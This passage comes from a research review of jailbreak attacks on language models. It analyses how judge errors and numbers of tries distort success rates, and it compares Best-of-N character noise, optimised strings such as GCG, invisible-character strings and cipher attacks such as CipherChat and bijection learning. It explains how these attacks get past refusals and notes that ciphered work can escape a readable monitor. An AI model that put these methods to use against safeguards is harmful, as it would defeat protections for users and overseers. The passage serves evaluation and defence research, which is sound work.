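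The best method was JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed answers as successes. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, matched people's verdicts on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the answers it counted as successes there were failures.

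The methods ranked in broadly the same order on both sets, although the sets contain different attacks. Mu reports results only for each set as a whole, so the comparison can't show whether JADES is equally accurate on ciphers and stories. Each set also came from the developers of one of the methods, who may have built their own idea of success into the labels. JADES did best on both sets, including the one its developers did not make.

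A judge can agree with people most of the time without detecting any successful attacks. In the second set, people marked only 73 of the 330 answers as successes, so a judge that never reports a success agrees with them 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues, who built this set, found that a method based on the safety classifier Llama Guard reported no successes. Another method, JailbreakRadar, reported about 305. The success rate for the same answers was therefore 0% according to the Llama Guard method, 22% according to people and 92% according to JailbreakRadar.

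A judging method's reliability also depends on the model behind it. With GPT-4o-mini, StrongREJECT found only 26% of the successes in the test by Huang and colleagues. Mu's figures imply that it found about 89% with a different model. Readers therefore can't tell how reliable a paper's judge was if the paper names StrongREJECT but not the model used with it.

Judging errors can also make attacks look weaker than they are. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), whose tests included Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 89.0% agreement between its three-model judge and human labels on 600 answers. False alarms were rare, but the judge missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks about biology and 11.4% of those about cybersecurity. Two equally effective attacks could therefore get different measured success rates if they were tested on different topics.

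### What judge error means for a twenty-point gap

In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and structured wrappers scored about twenty points above encodings and perturbations. On a set of 859 human-labelled answers, the benchmark's judges flagged 37.9% of the safe answers and missed 16.4% of the violating ones. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the rest.

If those error rates applied throughout the benchmark, the measured rate would be

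measured rate = 0.836 × true rate + 0.379 × (1 − true rate)

This gives a rate of 37.9% even when no answer is harmful, but the highest rate for any category was 35.7%, and several were close to 12%. The judges must therefore have flagged safe answers less often in the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. This means the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

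They do help to show what kind of error could produce the gap. If the judges made the same errors on every category, two attacks with equal true rates would also have equal measured rates. Shared errors would make a real difference look smaller:

measured gap = (share of harmful answers caught − share of safe answers flagged) × true gap

The term in brackets is less than 1, so errors of this kind can't turn a true gap of zero into a gap of twenty points.

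Judging errors that differ between categories can make equally effective attacks appear to have different success rates. Suppose that 10% of answers are harmful for both role-play and ciphers, and the judges catch 83.6% of the harmful answers in both categories. If they also flag 5% of the safe answers to ciphers and 27% of the safe answers to role-play, the measured rates are 12.9% for ciphers and 32.7% for role-play, close to the published figures. Maple and colleagues warn that error may vary between attacks, but they do not give error rates by category. Their results show that the judges flagged many more answers to role-play than to ciphers, but it is uncertain how many more were harmful.

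### More tries, more successes and more mistakes

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, rewriting by the target model succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna and the fictional scenario on 32%. But rewriting had five search streams of up to five revisions each, while the fictional scenario had a single answer. When the team gave the scenario five answers and limited rewriting to one stream of up to five revisions, the scenario succeeded on 66% of requests and rewriting on 16%.

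This doesn't show that the scenario is the better attack, because cutting four of the five streams removed starting points as well as tries, and a search that begins badly may not recover. The scenario's improvement is easier to interpret because only the number of answers changed. It was smaller than the formula for repeated tries would predict. If each answer had a 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five answers would succeed on 85% of requests.

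Repeating a request can work without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of the fifty plain requests 100 times, at a common setting that makes its answers vary. With one answer per request, the success rate on this model had been zero under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B. The team also read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. An attack that needed 100 tries to reach 50% on this model would therefore have no clear advantage over making the plain request 100 times.

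Extra tries also give the judge more chances to count a harmless answer as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, in 50 tries and 63% in 100. A noise attack that never obtains a harmful answer would therefore score 39.5% with 50 tries. It would rank above a story that gets one try and truly works on 30% of requests, because the story would score only 30.7% even if the judge caught every real success. The extra 0.7% comes from false successes.

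In practice, a judge's mistakes tend to cluster on certain kinds of answers. It may always label short refusals correctly but repeatedly mistake rambling answers to the same few requests for successes, in which case false successes accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts. But some attacks use far more than 50 tries. With 10,000 tries per request, a judge that errs independently on one harmless answer in 10,000 would still report a false success for 63% of requests.

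*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judging errors can change how noise attacks rank. The study included Best-of-N, which randomly changes the characters of a request up to 10,000 times and looks for an answer that the judge considers harmful. People then checked 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from Best-of-N and four other methods. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the methods before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

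The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. This probably lowers the Best-of-N score too much where several answers to one request were flagged, since only one of them needs to be a real success. The study's totals for its labels also conflict. It describes 78% of the checked answers as harmful, but its count of 1,437 is only 22%. The size of the correction is therefore uncertain, but the change in ranking is still a reason to distrust Best-of-N scores that nobody has checked by hand.

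The study's title refers to its finding that four other judges did little better than chance on answers that one judge had already flagged, excluding obvious refusals. The same judges would not necessarily get half of all answers wrong.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of altered characters with rewording needs a single definition of success. The judge should see the original request and a readable answer, with ciphers correctly decoded and foreign languages translated. People should then check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers for each kind of attack, because an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is biased towards one kind.

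For a fair comparison, both attacks and the plain request also need the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several attempt limits, since one attack may lead after a single try and another after a hundred. Attacks given equal tries may still use different amounts of computation. An optimised string may need hundreds of search steps before the target model gives its one final answer, and a rewriting attack may call other models many times. A fair report would list these search steps and extra model calls separately.

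The model that judges the results should not have helped to write or select the prompts, because a search can find prompts that score well with that judge without producing useful answers. Researchers should also repeat the whole experiment, including the search, to learn whether a new search would find an equally good prompt. A hundred answers from one run only show how much the target model varies.

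## Random character noise and optimised strings

Random character noise came last among the thirteen attacks that Xu and colleagues compared, with an average success rate of 18.1%. Yet in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues used the same method to make GPT-4o give harmful answers to 89% of requests. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of tries. Xu and colleagues appear to have allowed fewer than 300 per request, while Hughes and colleagues allowed 10,000.

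An optimised string also leaves the request in plain language, but a computer search chooses the added characters. Such a string can work far better than random noise if the attacker can measure how close each version comes to succeeding.

### Why one altered copy seldom works

Best-of-N shuffles the letters inside words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces a few characters with others. The question about banana bread might become "hOw Do i bkAe bnaANa bRaed?" A person or a capable model can still read it, and the model will usually recognise and refuse a harmful request written this way. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, misspellings and other changes of writing style barely shifted the results of three recent commercial models from their baselines.

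However, each altered copy gives the model a different sequence of tokens, and some copies are much more likely to work than others. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that this difference exists before the model starts to answer. A linear formula applied to the model's internal state at the end of the altered request explained 69% of the variation in success between copies of the same request, measured on a log scale. Biroli mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, but a separate check suggested that character noise follows the same overall pattern.

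Hughes and colleagues gave language models lists of altered requests that had succeeded and lists that had failed, and the models identified no difference between them. Since an attacker can't tell in advance which versions will work, the only option is to send many.

### Twenty-five copies on open-weight models

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured what an attacker gains from 25 altered copies of each request. In some runs, they randomly replaced, inserted or deleted a small share of the characters in the 450 requests then in SORRY-Bench. In others, they only added a block of random characters before, after or inside each request. In the main test, the model always picked its most probable next token, so the unaltered request had only one possible answer.

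Randomly deleting characters from the request raised the success rate by 11 to 21 percentage points on eight open-weight models. Adding a block of random characters usually raised it less. On Llama 3 8B, deletions added 16.4 points and a block at the end of the request added 2.4. Vega and colleagues suggest that this is because a block leaves the request's tokens unchanged, while edits inside words split those words into token sequences unlike those in refusal training. Heavier editing tended to increase the effect and longer blocks made little difference, which is consistent with this explanation.

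Most chatbots vary their answers to the same request, so an attacker can also send the plain request 25 times. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded with and without deletions under both conditions.

| Model | Plain, one fixed answer | Deletions, 25 copies, fixed output | Plain, 25 varied answers | Deletions, 25 copies, varied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 29.8 | 26.0 | 32.2 |
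| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | 66.4 | 77.3 | 74.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 61.3 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 90.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 96.4 |

With varied output, repeating the plain request did better than deletions on five of the eight models, but the scoring favoured the plain request. To limit false successes, Vega and colleagues required the judge to flag at least two of the 25 answers to the deletions, while one flagged answer was enough for the plain request. If one is enough for both, deletions lead on five models, by 3 to 20 points, and trail clearly only on Vicuna, though this rule also counts more harmless answers as successes because the judge flagged them by mistake. With 25 tries, noise helps on some models, but much of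 its apparent gain under fixed output comes from comparing 25 answers with one.

The team also tested GPT-4o with fixed output. Deletions raised its rate from 34.9% to 44.2%, and no other kind of noise added more than 5.3 points.

### Ten thousand copies on commercial models

Hughes and colleagues took 159 direct requests from HarmBench and sent up to 10,000 altered copies of each, stopping when GPT-4o judged an answer harmful. People then reviewed every flagged answer, which guards against false successes like those that inflated Best-of-N's score on Gemma-3-1B. The reviewers accepted incomplete answers if they gave information relevant to the request. Liu and colleagues' stricter standard would have given lower success rates.

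The table gives the ASR per request, in percent.

| Target model | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1 | 85.1 | 94.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 84.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 74.4 | 88.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2 | 62.7 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4 | 41.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 29.6 | 49.7 |

When Hughes and colleagues sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. On the GPT and Claude models, more than half of the eventual successes came within the first 100 altered copies. They estimated the cost for GPT-4o at about $9 for 100 copies and $866 for 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in spending did not quite double the success rate.

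The attack also worked on reasoning models. Hughes and colleagues added OpenAI's o1 to the list of models it succeeded against in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A comment under the team's LessWrong post, also called *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, gives a success rate of 69.2% on o1-mini after 3,000 copies. Xu and colleagues had reached 3.5% on o1-mini with far fewer attempts, although they used different requests and judges.

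These models are all old now. The audit by Latif and colleagues covers newer ones, but it tested only one reply per prompt, so it can't show the effect of sending thousands of copies of a prompt.

### The fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues found that a single formula describes how success grows with the number of copies on most of the models:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

ASR is the fraction of requests that succeed within N copies, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constant a is the value of the left side at N = 1. The exponent b determines how quickly extra copies help, because each tenfold increase in N multiplies the left side by 10^(−b).

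For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR rose from 0.4119 with 100 copies to 0.6270 with 1,000, so −log(ASR) fell from 0.887 to 0.467. This tenfold increase in copies multiplied −log(ASR) by 0.467 / 0.887 = 0.526, which makes b about 0.28. If the next tenfold increase has the same effect, −log(ASR) at 10,000 copies will be 0.467 × 0.526 = 0.246. The forecast ASR is then e^(−0.246), or 78.2%, and the measured rate was 78.0%.

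The same calculation comes within 1.3 points of the measured rate on each of the other five models. If the law still held after another tenfold increase, to 100,000 copies, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about 88%.

This example makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the published rates for 100 and 1,000 copies use data from the full runs of 10,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law using only 1,000 copies, their forecasts for 10,000 were off by 4.4 points on average. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

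### Noise against plain repetition

Hughes and colleagues tested whether noise helps more than asking again by comparing 500 altered copies of a request with 500 repeats of the original, letting the model's output vary in both cases. Noise succeeded about 3.5 times as often as repetition on two of the three models they highlight and 22 times as often on the third. The sentence that reports these ratios seems to swap GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the paper's table of success rates is right, the rates were about 19% with repetition and 66% with noise on GPT-4o, 3% and 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 7% and 23% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

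The team also ran the attack with fixed output. Repeating the unchanged request then achieved almost nothing. Adding noise still worked, though its success rate fell by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). On these models, most of the benefit of extra tries came from changing the input.

This result supports noise more strongly than the one from Vega and colleagues, and it covers larger models and more tries. Plain repetition can still work well against a weaker model, as Nguyen and colleagues showed with Llama 2.

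An altered copy that succeeds once often fails when it is sent again. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful copies 100 times each, allowing the models' output to vary, the average rate of harmful answers ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The noise had made a harmful answer more likely, but the first success also depended on chance.

### Easy requests and stubborn ones

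The simple formula for success within N tries, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds, predicts that failures should disappear much faster than the power law does. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the Best-of-N data to explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They found that the formula describes each individual request well, and that the slower curve appears only in the average because p differs enormously between requests.

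Suppose a quarter of the requests have a 10% chance of success per copy, a quarter have 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. The average chance is about 2.8%. The table compares the success rate that the simple formula gives for this average with the true rate across all four groups.

| Copies | Simple formula with the average p (%) | True rate for the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.5 | 18.9 |
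| 100 | 94.0 | 43.5 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 68.2 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 90.8 |

After 100 copies, nearly every request in the first group has succeeded, but most of those in the last two groups have not. With each further tenfold increase in copies, the requests in roughly one more group succeed. The true rates are close to GPT-4o's, which were 49%, 74% and 89% for the last three rows.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then −log(ASR) is proportional to N^(−b) for large N. The converse holds under mild conditions. When b is small, many requests have a tiny chance of success, so adding copies raises ASR slowly.

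The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with Best-of-N improving faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to this model had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so the data contained no group of requests that very rarely succeed to hold down the average.

Some requests succeed almost at once and others may need far more than 10,000 copies, so an ASR of 78% after 10,000 copies doesn't mean that every request has a 78% chance of success. Requests that need many copies on one model also tend to need many on others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of copies each needed, the rank correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models.

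### Forecasting from a small test

If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a small number of tries and calculate the rest of the curve. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the success rates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N this gives

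ASR ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If α is 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many copies. Under the simple formula, in which every request has the same p, each additional copy would shrink it by the same proportion.

Biroli argues that no fixed exponent exists. On the open-weight models in that study, the exponent for the share of requests left unbroken rose from 0.1 at two altered copies to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli attributes this to extremely resistant requests being rarer than a Beta distribution implies. In the proposed model, each request has its own baseline resistance, and each altered copy has a further barrier of random height.

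Biroli fitted this model to runs of up to 100 copies on two small Qwen2.5 models and then predicted results for up to 10,000. The predicted share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve. Hughes and colleagues did underestimate attack success on the easiest models, although they attribute the error partly to how they resampled short runs.

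The success rates in Biroli's study are less trustworthy than the shape of the curves. In a blind check of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, people found only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a second, stricter judge. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded, but the fitted model still extrapolated well. The study covers only language models with three to nine billion parameters, because larger ones were too expensive to run and the terms of service of commercial models prohibited such tests.

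### What an optimised string does

A random-noise attack learns only whether each copy worked. The search for an optimised string measures partial progress as well, using the way that language models write. A model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If an answer opens with a word such as "Sure", the most likely continuation is usually the rest of a helpful answer. The search therefore looks for a string s that makes a compliant opening y as probable as possible when added to the request x. In symbols, it maximises

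log P(y | x, s)

The search changes part of the string, checks whether the opening has become more probable, keeps the changes that help, and repeats. Suppose one change raises the probability of the opening from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still refuse almost every time, so an attacker would have to read the probabilities, not just the replies, to see that the change was a large improvement.

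A compliant opening is only a stand-in for a harmful answer, so a tester still has to judge the whole answer.

The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023. It uses the model's gradients to find promising changes, so the attacker needs full access to the model's internals. The later "simple adaptive attack" works without gradients. It combines a hand-written template with a string found by trying random changes and keeping those that make the desired opening of the reply more probable. Xu and colleagues class GCG as a white-box attack and the adaptive attack as a black-box attack that uses a surrogate model in place of the target. An ordinary chat window doesn't show gradients or probabilities, so the search usually needs an open-weight model.

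### From the 2023 models to newer ones

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects results for these attacks on three open-weight models from 2023. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna 13B, 92% to Mistral 7B and 54% to Llama 2 7B. The adaptive attack reached 100% on all three. Rewording requests with persuasion reached 92% on Llama 2, which was higher than GCG but lower than the adaptive attack. These numbers come from several papers, which may have allowed different numbers of tries.

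Results on later models vary much more. Xu and colleagues tested the adaptive attack, which combines a template with an optimised string, on ten models. It worked on more than 90% of requests to six of them but on hardly any to the other four. Five of the ten models were available only through their companies' services, so at least one of the six vulnerable models must have been closed. Keeping a model's parameters private was therefore not enough to stop the attack.

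Qwen2.5-Max, one of the four apparently resistant models, was vulnerable on the second set of requests. That leaves at most three models with consistently low attack success rates. The results show that resistance was possible by 2025, but not that every newer model had it.

The adaptive attack also used the most tokens of the thirteen attacks. On Llama 3 8B, it used roughly 15 times as many per request as random noise and 78 times as many as nested rewriting.

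Attackers who can't measure the target model's probabilities have the most need for strings that transfer, meaning strings found on one model that also work on another. The adaptive attack had the highest transfer rate in the test by Xu and colleagues, but its string may have contributed little, because the attack also includes a template in ordinary language that any model can follow.

A string on its own should transfer less easily, because the search tunes a particular sequence of tokens. Gao and colleagues show that Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 split some characters into different tokens, so the two models can receive the same string as different sequences. They also found that different compliant openings worked best on different models. Optimised strings tend to look like improbable text and to stop working after small changes, which makes them easier to defend against.

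Gao and colleagues also built strings entirely from invisible characters, so the attacked request looks identical to the original on a screen. After optimisation, these strings succeeded on 80% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 98% to Llama 2 7B, and 100% to both Vicuna 13B and Mistral 7B. Random strings of the same characters succeeded on between 0% and 28%, so the difference must come from the search and the many extra tries it involved. The test used fifty requests and GPT-4 as the judge, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 72 points on every model.

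### When altered text does better than rewording

With about the same number of tries, rewording usually succeeds more often than noise. Vega and colleagues gave their best type of noise and a fictional scenario 25 tries each, and gave 27 to an attack in which another model keeps revising the request. The revised requests did best or tied for best on all eight models. On Llama 3.1 8B they raised the success rate by 83 points, compared with 19 for noise. The fictional scenario beat noise on six models. It trailed narrowly on Llama 3 8B and by 11 points on Llama 3.1 8B, where it raised the success rate by only 8 points.

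This comparison may overstate how well rewording works. Vega and colleagues describe a case in which the revising model softened a request for an insulting comment into a request for a critic's opinion. The target model responded with something closer to constructive criticism, and the judge still counted it as a success. With noise, the model answered the original request and wrote an insult. Random spelling changes seldom alter what the attacker is asking for, so a judge that ignores such softening will understate how well noise works compared with rewording.

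Noise was also faster to try. On Llama 2 7B, each noisy try took 0.14 seconds, including the model's answer, compared with 0.36 for the fictional scenario and 0.59 for repeated revision. An attacker could therefore make about four noisy tries in the time of one revision. The team did not test whether the extra tries would close the gap.

The advantage of noise grows when an attacker can automate the tries, check the answers easily and avoid being blocked. Best-of-N got harmful answers to most requests on five of the six commercial models in the table, even though the attack would have looked harmless in a benchmark that tested only one altered copy of each request. A limit on the number of tries would remove much of this advantage, especially for requests that need many tries.

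Attackers can also combine noise with other methods. Hughes and colleagues placed a fixed text before each request and applied noise to both. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this text was a long series of example exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The examples alone worked on 6.3% of requests, noise alone on 74.2% after 6,000 copies, and the two together on 89.2%. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, noise with an added text needed only 71 copies to match the success rate of noise alone with 6,000. One reason to use noise, then, may be to strengthen a prompt that already makes refusal less likely.

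Optimised strings have their clearest advantage when the attacker can download the target model, because the attacker can then measure the effect of each change directly. But the same attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing, as Dolphin's developers did, and then ask in plain language.

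## Ciphers and encodings

An encoding attack alters far more characters than random noise does, but it works only if the model can recover the meaning. The prompt often also gives the model the new task of decoding the text. Encoding is therefore a separate category from altering characters and from rewording, and its results are weak evidence about either.

### The capability threshold

Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that a model must decode. A model below this threshold can't interpret the prompt, so it responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety.

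A model above the threshold may still refuse. If its refusal training carries over to encoded requests, it decodes the text, recognises what the user wants and declines. If the training doesn't carry over, a failure that researchers call mismatched generalisation, the model decodes the request and answers it. The success rate is roughly the product of two shares:

ASR = share of requests decoded × share of decoded requests answered harmfully

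Suppose one model decodes 10% of requests and answers 80% of those harmfully, while another decodes all of them and answers 8% harmfully. Both have an attack success rate of 8%. If the first model's successor decodes more requests and its refusal training stays the same, its success rate should rise. Better decoding can't raise the second model's success rate, because it already decodes every request.

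A model that decodes and complies with harmful requests in a given encoding should remain vulnerable until its developers extend refusal training to that encoding. The success rate of attacks using any one encoding should therefore start near zero, rise as models learn to read it, and fall if refusal training comes to cover it. An attacker can then move to a harder encoding.

### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, observed all three outcomes with CipherChat, a method that enciphers the request and uses a prompt to give the model a role and some examples of harmful answers. People checked whether the models' answers were natural and relevant, and GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe. The table shows the results for English requests about crime in one standard computer encoding.

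| Model | Sensible answers (%) | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 68.3 |
| Claude 2 | 96 | 0 |

Llama 2 could not hold a conversation in the encoding. GPT-4 could, and it often complied with harmful requests written that way, although it gave no unsafe answers to the same requests in plain English. Claude 2 evidently understood the encoding too but gave no unsafe answers. Success rates alone would make Claude 2 and Llama 2 look equally resistant.

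GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it could read more of the requests rather than because it was more willing to comply. Dividing unsafe answers by sensible ones gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4, though these figures are rough because people checked only fifty answers for each encoding.

CipherChat's success rates come partly from how it frames the request, not only from the cipher. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate for this encoding fell from 68.3% to 2.0%. They also tested SelfCipher, a variant that keeps only the role and the harmful examples, all in plain language. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time, slightly more often than with the encoding.

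Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers that could not have appeared in the models' training data. None of these worked, even with more than ten examples in the prompt.

### Larger and newer models

A year later, invented ciphers did work. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models randomly generated codes within the prompt, then made harmful requests in those codes. With twenty tries per request, the attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 HarmBench requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82.1% with Claude 3 Haiku and 78.1% with Claude 3 Opus. It reached 64.1% on GPT-4o-mini with 36 tries and 59.1% on GPT-4o with 40. People removed false successes from these counts. Eleven older encodings together reached between 15% and 40%, counting a request as a success if any one of them worked.

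Moderately difficult codes worked best. The models tended to refuse when the code was too easy and to write nonsense when it was too hard, so the same model could produce all three outcomes.

Huang, Li and Tang conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their main success rates only partly support this. The rate was lower for Claude 3 Opus than for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o was attacked with slightly more tries. Their finding that harder codes work better against stronger models fits the threshold better.

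Two other papers distinguish whether a model can decode a cipher from whether it complies with the request. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reports that combining two ciphers nearly doubled a success rate of 40%, but that smaller models decoded the combination too rarely to show the effect. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) describes a test in which models had to write their answers in cipher. This almost doubled the success rate when the model understood the question, but made no notable difference across all cases because the models so often failed to handle the cipher.

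Many ciphers were still too hard for most models in 2025. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that most of the models it tested almost never decoded the more complex ciphers exactly. But reasoning models could already handle enough ciphers to be vulnerable. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), 81.3% of 1,583 harmful prompts worked on OpenAI's o4-mini in at least one of several ciphers. Stacking more ciphers raised the success rate up to a point, then lowered it.

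The test by Xu and colleagues allows a broader comparison, because they ran CipherChat on all ten of their models.

| Model | Year | Parameters | CipherChat ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Undisclosed | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 20.5 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Undisclosed | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Over 600 billion | 40.0 |
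| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Undisclosed | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Undisclosed | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Undisclosed | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion | 50.0 |

The rates show no steady trend by date. The two models known to be very large were more vulnerable than two of the three small ones, which is consistent with the threshold. But the third small model, Mistral 7B, had the highest rate. That model may have responded mainly to CipherChat's role and harmful examples, which need no decoding, or the judges may have mistaken confused answers for harmful ones.

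Of the thirteen attacks, the cipher was the least effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo but the second most effective on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it beat persuasion by 27.5 points. A newer model that resists most other attacks can therefore be relatively weak against ciphers. The 0.5% result on o1-mini is harder to interpret because the study reports no decoding rates, so the model may have refused the requests or misread them.

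These results support the first half of the predicted curve, in which models become vulnerable to ciphers that earlier models could not read. There is less evidence for the later fall in vulnerability. Claude 2 could read an encoding and still gave no harmful answers, but none of the studies here tracks one encoding across several generations of a model while measuring both decoding and refusal. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives examples of ciphers still working on models as recent as GPT-5.5.

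### How much ability survives a cipher

A model that decodes a request and agrees to help may still give a worse answer than usual, because decoding takes effort and can cause mistakes. This loss of quality is called the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic measured it for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to attack its systems, and from expert red-teamers, who look for weaknesses on behalf of organisations such as government safety institutes.

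They applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions about science, mostly biology, so refusal was not the issue. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the most accurate. The loss is

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across five sets of questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the sets that needed the most and the least reasoning.

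| Model | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, jailbroken | Recall, plain | Recall, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

On both sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. One other set, on planning DNA cloning, remained difficult, and Opus 4.6's score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

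These averages cover all 28 jailbreaks, so they understate the losses from ciphers. The nine other jailbreaks caused losses of less than 10% in every model above Haiku 4.5, while losses from complex ciphers stayed high further up the range of models. But even if those nine had caused no loss in Opus 4.6, its average loss from the ciphers would have been only about 11%.

Much of the difference between models comes from how well they decode the text. When Zhu and colleagues examined the answers of three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more tokens caused larger losses in accuracy, while the strangeness of the text, measured by how badly a model predicted it, had no clear effect.

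The multiple-choice format probably makes the losses look smaller than they would be for an attacker who needs written instructions. In some versions of the test, the answer options were in plain text, so a model that had decoded nothing could still guess or use them as clues.

Jailbreaks also reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals did biology research tasks under nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, and its score fell by 40% on average. With the original prompts, the model decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain language that a monitor could read. When the researchers told it to stay in cipher, it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

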